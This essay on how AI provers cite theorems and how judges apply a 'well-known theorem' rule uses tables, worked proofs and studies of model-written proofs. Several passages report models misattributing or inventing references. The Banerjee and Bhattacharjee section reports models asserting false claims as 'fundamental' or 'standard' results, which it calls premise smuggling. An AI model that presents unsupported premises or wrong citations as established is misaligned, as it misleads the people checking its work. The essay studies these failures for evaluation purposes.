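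A prover that can carry out a step has little need to cite a theorem for it, so references tend to appear at the steps it cannot do or would need pages to do. Good mathematicians also cite theorems at the hardest points. In the proof that n! is not a square, Bertrand's postulate supplies the hardest part, and citing it is sound. A reference at a hard step is therefore not a sign of bad faith, but it does show a judge where to look. A judge who takes references on trust may check only the easy parts of the proof.

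The well-known-theorem rule targets these steps. Under the rule, a prover that is stuck on a step must cite a result the judge can look up, find a proof, or admit the gap. In the queue problem, no well-known theorem supplies the missing bound, so a prover that followed the rule would have had to find the counting argument or admit the gap.

The studies may exaggerate the pattern, however. Judges look hardest at proofs that fail, and they are more likely to remember an invented theorem at the key step than a wrong page number in a proof that works. None of these studies compares how often bad references appear in correct and incorrect proofs. Several cases also don't fit the pattern.

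In one case, Epoch AI gave Deep Think a problem about a sorting procedure whose solution depends on a formula from a 2020 paper by Colin Defant. Deep Think stated the formula correctly but credited it to a 2000 paper by Mireille Bousquet-Mélou, which does not contain it. When asked, it named the right paper, but with the wrong journal and links that did not work. The mathematics was right, and the only argument missing was the proof of the formula, which anyone would have cited. A judge who did not find the formula in the 2000 paper could easily have concluded that Deep Think had made it up.

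It can be hard to tell a copying error from an invented reference. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's program extracted 22 references from the eight proofs and matched 16. They could not confirm that any of the other six were fabricated. One matched reference credited a paper on the slice filtration to "J. H. Ravenel", whose initials are D. C. They considered the paper real, but could not tell whether the wrong initials were a copying error or part of an invented attribution. Because one person read only eight proofs, the absence of confirmed fabrications is little evidence about other models.

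A proof can also be sound while its references are poor. For *First Proof*, Tamara Kolda asked for a faster way to solve a large system of equations. The best AI answer was correct and needed less computation than her own solution. She then searched for its main idea and found it in an existing paper, which the model had not properly credited. This failure of scholarship matters a good deal in research, but a judge could check the proof without the missing reference.

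The mathematician Dan Romik, who also tested Deep Think for Epoch AI, asked it for a proof of a lemma in number theory and a report on a famous open problem. Its references appeared to be accurate both times, and the report cited a recent paper he hadn't known about. Romik and Ivanisvili used the same model, but Romik asked about well-studied topics, which had plenty of real literature to cite.

A proof can be incomplete even when its reference is correct. On a research-level problem in *QEDBENCH*, Gemini 3.0 Pro found the right paper and summarised it plausibly, but did not explain its core idea in detail. The grader wrote that the answer "should not be considered a proof", but gave it half marks because the problem was so hard. A judge therefore has to check that the proof contains the argument the problem requires, as well as that the source is real.

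### Citations in late 2026

Newer models cite better, but they still make mistakes. In April 2026, *QED* (2026) reported that Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5, working without a separate checker, made errors in a high percentage of their citations in research-level proofs. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), by then a regular benchmark, tested five AI systems on ten new research problems. About thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system wrote them, and First Proof found that leading models cited the literature "substantially better than before".

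Even so, the referees judged the citations adequate in only 4 of the 10 solutions by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra solved 7 of the problems, so at least 3 of its correct solutions had inadequate citations. ProofCouncil solved 9 problems and had adequate citations in 7 solutions. Adequate citation included giving proper credit for earlier work, which Kolda's AI answer failed to do. A solution with inadequate citations in October 2026 may therefore have omitted a reference rather than invented one, so these figures can't be compared with Ivanisvili's six out of eight.

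ProofCouncil's citations were better, but it was expensive to run. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), it combines GPT-6 Astra with models from Anthropic and Google and cost $1,888 to run on the ten problems, while Astra alone cost $36.

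## Which theorems count as well known

To keep out references like these, a judge has to decide which theorems are well known. Dekoninck and colleagues' instructions for provers and judges combine four tests: whether the theorem has a standard name, whether Wikipedia or a similar source has a page about it, whether students meet it at school or early in a mathematics degree, and whether a judge can find its statement online immediately.

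Pythagoras's theorem passes all four tests and an invented lemma should fail them all, but many results pass only some. For example, every first course in analysis includes the fact that a convergent sequence of real numbers is bounded, meaning that all its terms lie between two fixed numbers. This fact passes the syllabus and search tests, but it has no standard name and no Wikipedia article of its own.

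The Gorenstein–Harada theorem classifies some of the finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite groups. Probably few mathematicians outside finite group theory could state it, but it has a name and a Wikipedia article, so a search finds it at once. The article is four sentences long and does not list the groups, so a judge who found it still could not check a proof that used the theorem.

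The article test also has borderline cases. Bang's theorem, about the prime factors of 2ⁿ − 1, has a name but gets only a sentence in the article on a more general theorem. Wikipedia's list of named inequalities includes Carlson's inequality, but the link leads to a biography of Fritz Carlson. The prover's instructions call for a page that describes the result, and it is unclear whether a few lines on another page are enough.

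On its own, the search test would allow almost any published result, because a judge can find even last week's preprint in seconds if the prover gives its title. This may be why INSAIT guaranteed acceptance only to theorems that also have a Wikipedia article.

### Nine results and four tests

The eight named theorems in the table below range from one taught in school algebra to one whose proof is among the longest in mathematics. Wikipedia has an article on each, with its statement, conditions and sources, but few of the articles contain a full proof.

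| Result | What it states | Proof on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| AM–GM inequality | The average of n non-negative numbers is at least the nth root of their product, and the two are equal only if all the numbers are equal | Several full proofs |
| Muirhead's inequality | For positive numbers, a symmetric sum is at least as large when exponents with the same total are more spread out (for example, x³ + y³ + z³ ≥ 3xyz) | A one-sentence hint |
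| Zsigmondy's theorem | If a > b are positive whole numbers with no common factor, aⁿ − bⁿ has a prime factor that divides no aᵏ − bᵏ with k < n, apart from listed exceptions | None |
| Bertrand's postulate | There is a prime between n and 2n for every whole number n > 1 | A full proof in a separate article |
| Dirichlet's theorem on primes in progressions | The sequence a, a + d, a + 2d, … contains infinitely many primes if a and d have no common factor | An outline, and a full proof of one special case |
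| Mihăilescu's theorem | 8 and 9 are the only consecutive perfect powers | None |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | No positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n > 2 | An outline in a separate article |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Every finite simple group belongs to one of three broad classes or is one of 26 exceptions | None (the proof fills tens of thousands of pages) |
| Convergent sequences are bounded | As above | No article of its own |

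The four tests give these results:

| Result | Name | Article | Syllabus | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM–GM inequality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Muirhead's inequality | Yes | Yes | Rarely, outside olympiad training | Yes |
| Zsigmondy's theorem | Yes | Yes | Rarely, outside olympiad training | Yes |
| Bertrand's postulate | Yes | Yes | Often, in a first number theory course | Yes |
| Dirichlet's theorem | Yes | Yes | Statement early, proof later | Yes |
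| Mihăilescu's theorem | Yes | Yes, as "Catalan's conjecture" | No | Yes |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Yes | Yes | Statement at school, proof for specialists | Yes |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Yes | Yes | Statement late in a degree, proof for specialists | Yes |
| Convergent sequences are bounded | No | No | Yes | Yes |

All eight named theorems pass the name, article and search tests, so only the syllabus test separates them. A judge who ignores that test will accept all eight, including the classification of finite simple groups, in a proof for a school contest. The fact that convergent sequences are bounded is easier than any of them, but it is the only result that fails the name and article tests. This does little harm, because the prover can prove the fact in two sentences. From some point on, every term is within 1 of the limit. Only finitely many terms come before that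 point, so the whole sequence is bounded.

The syllabus test is hard to apply because "taught" can mean stated or proved. Many schoolchildren hear of Fermat's Last Theorem, but hardly any will study its proof. If students only have to learn the statement, both it and Dirichlet's theorem pass. If they have to learn the proof, both fail, and so might the fundamental theorem of algebra (every non-constant polynomial has a complex root), which students often use long before they see a proof.

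Olympiad contestants learn Muirhead's inequality and Zsigmondy's theorem in training, but many mathematics graduates have never heard of them. A strict syllabus test therefore excludes them, even though they are standard tools in the contests the problems come from.

### One equation, three proofs

The equation 3ᵐ − 2ⁿ = 1, which the two versions of the rule treat differently, has exactly two solutions in positive whole numbers: m = n = 1, and m = 2 with n = 3. A one-line appeal to Mihăilescu's theorem settles every case where m and n are both greater than 1, while an elementary proof takes a paragraph.

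If n = 1, then 3ᵐ = 3 and m = 1. If n is at least 2, then 2ⁿ is a multiple of 4, so 3ᵐ leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. The powers of 3 leave remainders 3, 1, 3, 1 and so on, so m is even, say m = 2c. Then 2ⁿ = 3²ᶜ − 1 = (3ᶜ − 1)(3ᶜ + 1), so both factors are powers of 2. They differ by 2, and the only powers of 2 that do so are 2 and 4. Hence 3ᶜ = 3, which gives c = 1, m = 2 and n = 3.

This argument uses only school algebra. Gersonides settled the case of powers of 2 and 3 in 1343. Preda Mihăilescu's 2002 proof of the general theorem relies heavily on the theory of cyclotomic fields, a branch of algebraic number theory.

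Zsigmondy's theorem, with a = 3 and b = 1, gives a third proof. If m is at least 3, then 3ᵐ − 1 has a prime factor that does not divide 3 − 1 = 2. This factor is odd, so 3ᵐ − 1 cannot be a power of 2. The prover can check m = 1 and m = 2 by hand. It must check m = 2 because the theorem excludes exponent 2 when a + b is a power of 2, and here a + b = 4. A prover that forgot this exception would conclude that 3² − 1 is not a power of 2 and miss the solution 9 − 8 = 1. A judge with the article open could catch the mistake quickly, since the theorem's statement includes the exceptions.

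All three proofs are correct and easy to check, but they show different things about the prover. Suppose the equation were 3ᵐ − 2ⁿ = 5. Mihăilescu's theorem no longer helps, because it is about powers that differ by 1, but the elementary method still works. Remainders on division by 3 show that n is even, and remainders on division by 4 then show that m is even. Writing m = 2c and n = 2d gives (3ᶜ − 2ᵈ)(3ᶜ + 2ᵈ) = 5, so the factors are 1 and 5. Therefore 3ᶜ = 3 and 2ᵈ = 2, and the only solution is 9 − 4 = 5. A prover that found the elementary proof for the first equation could probably solve this one too, but citing Mihăilescu's theorem gives no evidence that a prover could.

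### Fermat's Last Theorem and the roots of 2

Fermat's Last Theorem gives an even more lopsided proof that the nth root of 2 is irrational for every n ≥ 3. Suppose this root equals p/q, where p and q are positive whole numbers. Then pⁿ = 2qⁿ = qⁿ + qⁿ, which Fermat's Last Theorem rules out.

Mathematicians tell this proof as a joke, but it is correct. It does not cover the square root of 2, because the theorem requires n > 2. The usual proof works for all n ≥ 2. The number of 2s in the prime factorisation of pⁿ is a multiple of n, while the number in that of 2qⁿ is one more than a multiple of n, so pⁿ and 2qⁿ cannot be equal.

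As with the factorial example, the short proof is circular only if the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem assumed the claim about roots of 2. It may look circular because that claim is the special case of the theorem in which two of the numbers are equal, so any proof of the theorem has to cover it.

Here the usual proof does not need to assume it. Mathematicians normally begin by dividing out common factors until no two of the three numbers share one. If the first two numbers are both q, then q must be 1, so pⁿ = 2. No whole number p satisfies this, since 1ⁿ is too small and 2ⁿ is too big. This settles the special case before Andrew Wiles's much harder work begins.

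A judge still could not rule out that something in the large literature behind Wiles's proof uses the irrationality of some root of 2. If something did, the theorem would hold anyway, because that step has an elementary proof. But citing the theorem would then give a reader no reason to believe the claim, since the reader would have to accept the claim before accepting the theorem.

Citing Dirichlet's theorem can replace a solution in the same way. A standard exercise is to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, and the theorem gives this immediately. The elementary proof is to multiply together any finite list of such primes, multiply by 4 and subtract 1. The result leaves remainder 3, so at least one of its prime factors does too, and that factor cannot be on the list. Wikipedia's article on Dirichlet's theorem contains this argument, so a judge who looked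 up the citation would find the solution the prover skipped.

### Checking a proof and measuring ability

A judge can check any of these citations quickly, so they should be acceptable if the rule exists to let judges verify proofs. But if the aim is to measure how well a model solves problems, they should get little credit, because other people did nearly all the work.

INSAIT's instructions favour accepting them. They state that there are always several ways to prove something, "all of which should be counted as correct", so a judge cannot fail a proof merely because it differs from the official solution.

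Elsewhere, however, the corpus judges provers on whether they could explain the steps they skip. The prover's guidelines warn that if a step is badly explained, a judge will assume the prover cannot explain it. Judges are told to assume the same when a proof calls a step trivial without good reason. A prover can therefore fail for skipping a page of algebra, because it might not have been able to do the algebra, but under the judges' version of the rule it can pass after skipping the whole problem by citing Mihăilescu's theorem.

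The syllabus test may be meant to close this gap, since it pushes the prover towards the methods the problem's setter had in mind, but it does so unreliably. It excludes Mihăilescu's theorem but allows Fermat's Last Theorem if hearing the statement at school is enough. It can also exclude an advanced theorem that helps with one small step and leaves the prover plenty to do.

A more direct rule would forbid citing any theorem that has the problem as a special case. This would exclude the proof about roots of 2 and the use of Dirichlet's theorem in the exercise about primes. It would probably also exclude using Mihăilescu's theorem on the first equation, although the theorem does not cover the cases with an exponent of 1. Zsigmondy's theorem is harder to classify, because the equation is not strictly a special case of it, but the solution follows from it in a few lines. Judges would still have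 to decide how much of the problem a citation may solve.

### What human contests allow

Human contests decide which theorems count as well known mostly by custom. The IMO has no official list of theorems that contestants may quote. Contestants at the IMO, the Putnam and most national olympiads generally quote standard theorems by name without proving them, but have to show that the theorems' conditions hold. The British Mathematical Olympiad asks for complete proofs of every assertion, though in practice nobody expects a contestant to prove the AM–GM inequality.

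Custom is less clear when a theorem solves the whole problem. A grader might accept the citation if the theorem is famous and the contestant states it correctly, or might decide that the contestant has avoided the task. A cautious contestant writes out an elementary proof if there is time. Marking schemes can also settle the question for each problem, as the scheme from Ma and colleagues does by giving no credit for merely stating a theorem.

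The corpus offers some indirect evidence of what former contestants consider reasonable, because its judges helped to write the grading instructions. Four experienced judges first graded about 300 proofs, around 35% of them twice. Dekoninck and colleagues then revised the instructions to remove ambiguities and settle borderline cases. The resulting test sets no limit on how advanced a theorem may be. But it was meant to keep verdicts consistent and avoid overly strict grading, so it may be more generous than the judges would be at an olympiad.

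There are good reasons to treat people and models differently. A contestant in an exam has no reference books and must remember Zsigmondy's theorem and its exceptions. That takes study, and recognising that the theorem applies takes some skill. The theorem probably appears many times in a language model's training data, so a correct citation from a model is less impressive.

Contest setters can also avoid problems that a famous theorem would make too easy, but only if the theorem already exists. The corpus includes problems from the IMO's 2000 shortlist, drawn up two years before Mihăilescu's proof. The setters could not have expected contestants to cite his theorem, but a model attempting one of these problems today can.

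### How good a boundary Wikipedia is

A judge can use Wikipedia to find out what each of the eight named theorems in the tables states and where to read more about it. The quality of the surrounding text varies.

The article on Muirhead's inequality contains a small error. The inequality compares two averages of positive numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, each defined by its own list of exponents. According to the article, the averages are equal only if the lists are identical or all the x's are equal. But the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the ordinary average of x₁ and x₂, even when x₁ and x₂ differ. The claim is correct if both lists are in decreasing order, a condition the article introduces only later. A prover that copied the claim could wrongly conclude that one average is strictly larger than the other.

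A worse error appears in the article on Sophie Germain's theorem, a partial result towards Fermat's Last Theorem. For each odd prime exponent, Germain looked for a second, "auxiliary" prime with certain properties. The article suggests that each exponent probably has infinitely many auxiliary primes, and that Germain therefore probably had a general proof. But Issai Schur showed in 1916 that each exponent has only finitely many. The mistake is in the commentary rather than the theorem, but a hurried judge may not distinguish the two.

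Coverage depends on what volunteers choose to write about, and it favours named results. The list of inequalities includes the Askey–Gasper and Babenko–Beckner inequalities, which many olympiad judges will never have seen, while basic facts without names have no pages. A prover is probably allowed to cite more theorems in a field where results are named after people than in one where they are left as numbered lemmas.

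Names can mislead as well. Wikipedia lists five results under "Chebyshev's theorem", including Bertrand's postulate and an inequality from statistics, so citing the name alone does not identify a theorem. Titles also do not show whether anyone has proved a result. Mihăilescu's theorem appears under the title "Catalan's conjecture". Legendre's conjecture, that there is always a prime between n² and (n + 1)², has an article but is still open. A prover might cite it by mistake because it resembles Bertrand's postulate, and the judge has to read the article's opening lines to learn that it is unproved.

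Mathematicians are sometimes wrong about whether a famous theorem has been fully proved. By the 1980s, many believed that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but the case of quasithin groups was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with two books totalling about 1,300 pages. The theorem would have passed the name test throughout that period.

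Which theorems count as well known also changes over time, and AI has sped up that change. The Riemann hypothesis had a Wikipedia article long before Alpöge proved it in November 2026, and until then a proof that relied on it was conditional. Wikipedia's editors soon recorded the proof in the article on conjectures. But the article on Bertrand's postulate still presents Adrian Dudek's result on how close together primes must be as a consequence of the hypothesis, without adding that the hypothesis is now a theorem. A prover may now use Dudek's result unconditionally, but a judge who relied on that article alone might object.

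A new result can reach Wikipedia before many people have checked it. Emil Artin conjectured in 1927 that every whole number other than −1 and the squares is a primitive root for infinitely many primes, meaning that its powers give every non-zero remainder on division by each of those primes. He also predicted how common those primes are. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof by an internal model that there are infinitely many such primes. Wikipedia's article on the conjecture already describes the proof, though it still lists the conjecture as a whole as unresolved. The result is easy to find, but few lecturers or textbook writers can have gone over its proof.

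### A rough public test or a fixed list

Evaluators could avoid many of these problems by publishing a list of permitted theorems. Each entry could state the theorem exactly, with its conditions, which would prevent confusion over names and make it easier to check how a prover used it. The prover and the judge would both know in advance whether Zsigmondy's theorem, for example, was acceptable. Evaluators could also ban a theorem for a particular problem, such as Mihăilescu's theorem for the equation 3ᵐ − 2ⁿ = 1.

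A list of allowed theorems would take a lot of work to compile and maintain. The corpus draws on many contests, so a list that covered every reasonable solution would be very long. It would also have to allow for theorems that come in several forms, such as Bertrand's postulate, for which Wikipedia gives three versions. Any omission would penalise a prover for finding an approach that the compilers had not considered. The compilers would also have to update the list as mathematicians and models proved new results.

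The Wikipedia test avoids most of this work and fits in one line of a prompt. Other people maintain Wikipedia, anyone can repeat the judge's search, and a proof that uses an unexpected theorem still has a fair chance of acceptance. Language models have probably read much of Wikipedia in training, so they can often guess which results have articles.

The rule's vagueness matters more when the penalty is severe. A prover without a search tool cannot confirm that a theorem has a Wikipedia page, and under the corpus's rules a wrong guess about whether an advanced result counts can score zero. Anyone can also edit Wikipedia, so in principle a person who wanted a result to count could write the article.

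The rough test seems better for a collection as large and varied as the corpus. Evaluators could easily improve it by specifying Wikipedia as of a particular date, since the site keeps old versions of its pages, and by requiring the prover to state each theorem in full. They could also drop the syllabus test, which causes most of the disagreements about named theorems. With only a few problems, as at an olympiad, it would also be practical to decide for each problem which theorems would make it too easy.

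## What the rule can and cannot certify

A judge who passes a proof written under the well-known-theorem rule may want to call the proof verified. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Well-known results are almost certainly true.
2. A judge can quickly find out what a well-known result states.
3. The prover must prove everything else on the page.
4. A judge can check what is on the page.

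If all four are true, the judge takes nothing on trust except theorems that deserve it.

However, citing a true theorem proves nothing if its conditions don't hold. By Rolle's theorem, if a function is continuous on an interval, has a slope at every point inside it and takes the same value at both ends, then its slope is zero somewhere inside. The function |x| equals 1 at both −1 and 1, but its slope is −1 to the left of 0 and 1 to the right, and it has no slope at 0. A proof that applied Rolle's theorem to |x| would cite a standard calculus theorem and wrongly conclude that the slope is zero somewhere. The argument excludes such proofs only if "everything else" includes the claim that each theorem's conditions hold, which the corpus guidelines don't explicitly require.

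### Fame as evidence of truth

The mathematical literature is less reliable than outsiders tend to assume. Anyone with the training can in principle replicate a mathematical result by reading the paper, but *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) notes that mathematicians know of many mistakes in print. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) reports that many mathematicians use published theorems without checking their proofs. The correctness of a new result then depends on how well referees checked the papers it cites, the papers those cite, and so on. Some referees read every line, while others regard correctness as the author's responsibility, and readers cannot tell which kind of referee a paper had. Geist and colleagues quote an interview in which a mathematician described the temptation to believe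 a fifty-page paper by a famous author when time is short.

We have more reason to distrust an obscure lemma than a famous theorem, because fewer people have read and used it. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argue that a proof is only the first step towards confidence in a theorem. They quote an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, most of which everybody ignores. A few attract readers, who put them in their own words, generalise them, use them in other proofs and connect them with other fields. Each use is another chance to find a contradiction. Carl Friedrich Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about remainders of squares. By 1979 there were more than fifty, so an error in one of them would not make the theorem less secure.

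De Millo and his co-authors meant this as an argument against formal verification of computer programs, which they expected to fail because nobody would read or reuse the proofs. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody could read through either, counts against that prediction. But their account of how people come to believe theorems with ordinary proofs doesn't depend on the prediction.

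Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen (2020) explain in *The role of testimony in mathematics* that many mathematicians will rely on a result without checking it only if several experts say they have checked the proof. Experts differ in background and habits, so they check in different ways, and one may catch what another missed. In a hypothetical case where each of five experts independently had a 50% chance of missing an error, all five would miss it about 3% of the time. But if all five skipped the same tedious lemma, the last four would not make an error in it any more likely to be found. A theorem's fame is therefore good evidence that it is correct to the extent that many people have checked its proof in different ways, and weaker evidence if they have only heard of it.

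Some well-known results have rested on flawed proofs. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. It stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw, and a judge who allowed well-known theorems in the 1880s would have let provers cite the result. *Accepted proofs* discusses some accepted proofs that mathematicians later repaired, because the plan was sound, and others that were fundamentally wrong. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson, whom Geist and colleagues quote, claims that many important theorems have only sketches and hints in place of proofs.

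The best reply is that a judge only needs the theorem to be true, even if its first proof was wrong. The four-colour theorem turned out to be true, so a proof that relied on it in 1885 had a true premise, even though nobody at the time had a good reason to believe it. Provers in contests also mostly cite old results that generations of students have worked through. The chance that the AM–GM inequality is false is negligible compared with the chance that the judge misreads the rest of the proof, which is at least 5% on the corpus figures. The assumption that a well-known theorem is true is weakest for theorems that became famous recently, including AI results that reached Wikipedia within weeks.

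### Finding out what a theorem states

A judge can usually find the statement of a famous theorem in a minute or two and settle most doubts about its wording with a textbook. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, raise the stranger worry that the prover may mean something different by it. Because a language model learns from finitely many examples, it may have picked up a concept that differs from the human one in some untested case, however many answers it gets right. They borrow the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of "quus", which agrees with addition until the total exceeds some enormous number. Similarly, a prover could use Bertrand's postulate correctly a hundred times and then, in an unusual setting, rely on something slightly different under the same name.

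A public statement of the theorem is a good defence against this, because the judge can compare the prover's version with it and need not rely on the prover's past record. But this works only if the prover writes out its version of the theorem instead of just writing "by Bertrand's postulate".

An article on Rolle's theorem can list the conditions, but the judge still has to notice that |x| has a corner.

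### A small model of unchecked citations

Suppose a proof depends on k citations that the judge has not checked, and each is defective with probability q, independently of the others. A citation is defective if the theorem does not exist, is false or misstated, does not apply, or depends on the statement being proved. The chance that all k citations are sound is (1 − q)ᵏ. With five citations, this is 0.59 if q is 0.1 and 0.95 if q is 0.01. These values of q are illustrative, not estimates for any model.

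Suppose half of the defective citations name theorems that are invented, false or misstated, and the other half name true theorems that do not apply. A rule that eliminated only the first half would reduce q from 0.1 to 0.05, and the chance that all five citations are sound would rise from 0.59 to 0.77. Raising that chance much further would require checking that each theorem's conditions hold.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because bad citations cluster. The program that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee used to look up references failed to match 5 of 12 references in proofs for Blumberg's topology question, but only 1 of 10 for the other two questions. Suppose that half of all proofs have no defective citations, and that in the other half each citation is defective with probability 0.2. The average defect rate is still 0.1, but the chance that all five citations are sound rises from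 0.59 to 0.66.

Differences in risk between citations in the same proof have the opposite effect, lowering the chance that all of them are sound. Provers often cite a theorem for the step they cannot do themselves, so that citation is riskier than the routine ones. If four citations each have a 0.01 chance of being defective and the decisive one has a 0.46 chance, the average is again 0.1, but all five are sound with probability only 0.52. By the AM–GM inequality, the product of the citations' chances of being sound is largest, for a given average, when those chances are equal. The simple formula can therefore underestimate or overestimate the probability that every citation is sound. It also leaves out claims the prover makes without a citation.

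### Eight proofs with real citations

Unjustified claims are the main finding of Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's June 2026 study. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced eight failed proofs, three each for Hairer's and Blumberg's questions and two for Nelson's. None of their 22 citations was confirmed as fabricated, but one person who read the proofs closely found that each depended on at least one claim the model had not justified.

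Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call this "premise smuggling". The term covers unsupported premises, which the prover asserts as standard without proof or reference. It also covers misapplied theorems, because the prover assumes without argument that their conditions hold.

The clearest case is Hairer's question about the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution over self-interacting random fields in three dimensions. The question is whether this measure is equivalent to the one that results from adding a fixed smooth function to the field. The answer from one run included the claim that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the Gaussian free field, the corresponding measure without the interaction, followed by the sentence "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory."

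If the Φ⁴₃ measure were equivalent to the free field, the model's answer would follow in a few lines. By the Cameron–Martin theorem, adding a smooth function to the free field gives an equivalent measure. The shifted Φ⁴₃ measure would then be equivalent to the shifted free field, hence to the free field, and hence to the original Φ⁴₃ measure. The Cameron–Martin theorem has a Wikipedia article and applies here. The argument works in two dimensions, where the interacting measure and the free field are equivalent. In three dimensions, however, they are mutually singular, meaning that some event has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other. The Φ⁴₃ measure and its shifted version are also mutually singular, so the model's answer was wrong.

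Stronger models made the same mistake. When Abouzaid and colleagues ran their own tests on this question in February 2026, the model again reasoned correctly from the false premise.

This proof fails under a strict reading of the well-known-theorem rule. The claim has no name and no article, so the prover was required to prove it. But a judge from another field might take "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" for an appeal to a well-known theorem. A judge who searched could easily find the true two-dimensional result and not notice that it differs from the claim. The rule therefore gives the judge little help in recognising that the claim is false.

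The other two runs on Hairer's question made less visible errors. One called it "a standard result" that the square and cube of the free field make sense as random fields after the usual corrections. As Hairer points out in his solution, this fails for the cube in three dimensions, because the correlation between nearby points grows too fast as they get closer. The other run expanded powers of the shifted field as if ordinary algebra applied, but the shift also changes the corrections. It named no theorem and called nothing standard at the faulty step, so a judge looking for doubtful citations would have found none there.

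Nelson's question shows how a real theorem can fail to apply. The question is whether one function W can serve for every member of an infinite class of representations. For each member there must be a second function V such that a certain integral of W times V is finite and never zero. The theorem of Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika covers only the standard form of this integral. Nelson's version adds a matrix u_Q, which changes from one representation to the next and alters the point at which W is evaluated. One run used the theorem as if u_Q made no difference, although the question depends on it. A judge who looked up the theorem would find that it exists and has eminent authors. To see the mistake, the judge would have to compare the two integrals symbol by symbol and know that the extra matrix matters.

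The second run on Nelson's question cited a "fundamental result" about where a related function becomes infinite, and concluded that the integral could not always be finite. This assumed that no choice of W and V could cancel the infinities, which was the point in question. In fact, a suitable W exists.

In the three proofs for Blumberg's question, the model applied results and arguments from the classical theory of slice filtrations in a more general setting, where they would need new proofs. In one proof, it also claimed that a key fact "follows directly from the definition".

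### What the premise detector caught

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also built a program to find unsupported premises. It searches for phrases such as "well-known", "standard argument", "clearly" and "fundamental result". It then passes each matching sentence, with about 300 characters of context, to a small Gemini model, which checks whether the claim is non-trivial, needed for the proof and unsupported. The search found six sentences. The model confirmed five and crashed on the sixth, an elementary fact that the prover had rightly called well known.

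All five confirmed flags were correct, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. The prover used no tell-tale phrase in the other four. Three of those proofs applied known results outside their proper setting, and the fourth was the one that misused ordinary algebra. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee think that also checking each named theorem's conditions against the proof would have caught the first three. Some later evaluations use verifiers that do this.

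The perfect score on the five flags is little evidence of how often the program raises false alarms, because every proof in the sample contained an unsupported premise and so none could be flagged wrongly. Sound proofs often use the same phrases. For example, Krasniqi correctly calls it "standard" that n! is never a perfect power.

The study's other numbers need as much caution. It covered only eight proofs on three questions, and only one person audited them. Gemini 2.5 Flash was weaker than the models in the *First Proof* tests, and far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee chose these three questions because the *First Proof* mathematicians had reported invented citations or unsupported premises on them. A category broad enough to include misapplied theorems will also cover many of the ways a proof can fail. Even if only 70% of failed proofs had such a premise,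 eight independent failed proofs would all have one about 6% of the time.

The study therefore gives no rate for AI-written proofs in general. Several worked examples do show that a proof can cite only real sources and still fail at the crucial step. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suspect that misapplied theorems are more common in stronger models, which can draw on more real theorems, but eight proofs from one weak model cannot test that.

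### Checking what is on the page

The third premise requires the prover to put everything else on the page, but the rule can ensure this for a particular proof only if the judge notices what is missing. The final premise assumes that the judge can then check what remains, and some of the *First Proof* answers show how hard this can be even without citations to look up.

Abouzaid asked whether a certain kind of surface made of flat faces can always be smoothed. The best AI solutions correctly smoothed the surface near each corner and then tried to join the pieces. One claimed that the edges and the corners have neighbourhoods that do not overlap, which is impossible because every edge ends at a corner. A student could see the problem once shown the sentence. Abouzaid knew from the start that there must be a gap, since the solution never discussed whether its choices at different corners and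 edges were compatible, but he still had to read it carefully to find the gap.

An expert can sometimes reject a proof without finding the faulty line. Several answers to Weinberger's question tried to show that a certain kind of space cannot exist, using only two of its general properties. Weinberger knew of a paper with examples that have both properties, so no argument from those properties alone could succeed. The answers did not mention these examples, so a judge with only general training would have had to find the error by reading the proof.

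A proof can also be correct but solve the wrong problem. Lauren Williams asked for a random process that settles into a given distribution, and ruled out processes defined using that distribution. Models answered with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which is famous, has a Wikipedia article and does what the article describes. But it uses the target distribution to define its steps, which Williams had excluded. In some attempts at Nelson's question, ChatGPT chose a different W for each representation, although the question required a single W for all of them. That is an easier problem with a well-known solution. Answers like these could fully satisfy the citation rule.

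Tanswell and Berg argue that proofs by language models are harder to check than proofs by people. Models produce long, professional-looking solutions whether or not the mathematics is right, and they often give an answer where a person would admit to being stuck. Fluent writing is therefore no longer a sign of competence. Tanswell and Berg expect this difficulty to remain even as models get better at reasoning.

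The best defence of the premise is that it is roughly true for contests, which the rule was written for. Contest problems have short solutions, the corpus judges had years of experience with them, and two judges usually reached the same verdict. The premise becomes less plausible as proofs get longer and move away from what the judge knows, and the rule does nothing to change that.

### Proofs that convince on their own

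Philosophers of mathematical practice have tried to describe the kind of proof the judge hopes for. In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Easwaran (2009) calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert will become convinced of the conclusion just by considering its steps, without needing to know who wrote the proof or how they found it.

Easwaran's main contrast is with the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers, which picks numbers at random and does a quick calculation with each. A number that is not prime passes each round with probability at most 1/4, so its chance of passing twenty rounds is less than one in a trillion. Someone who runs twenty rounds and sees the number pass therefore has very strong evidence that it is prime. A reader of the published calculation has much weaker evidence, because the author might have chosen the twenty numbers to get the desired result. The reader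 has to trust the author, so in Easwaran's view the argument is not transferable. Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, argues that such arguments are transferable on any suitable definition. Both regard ordinary deductive proofs as transferable.

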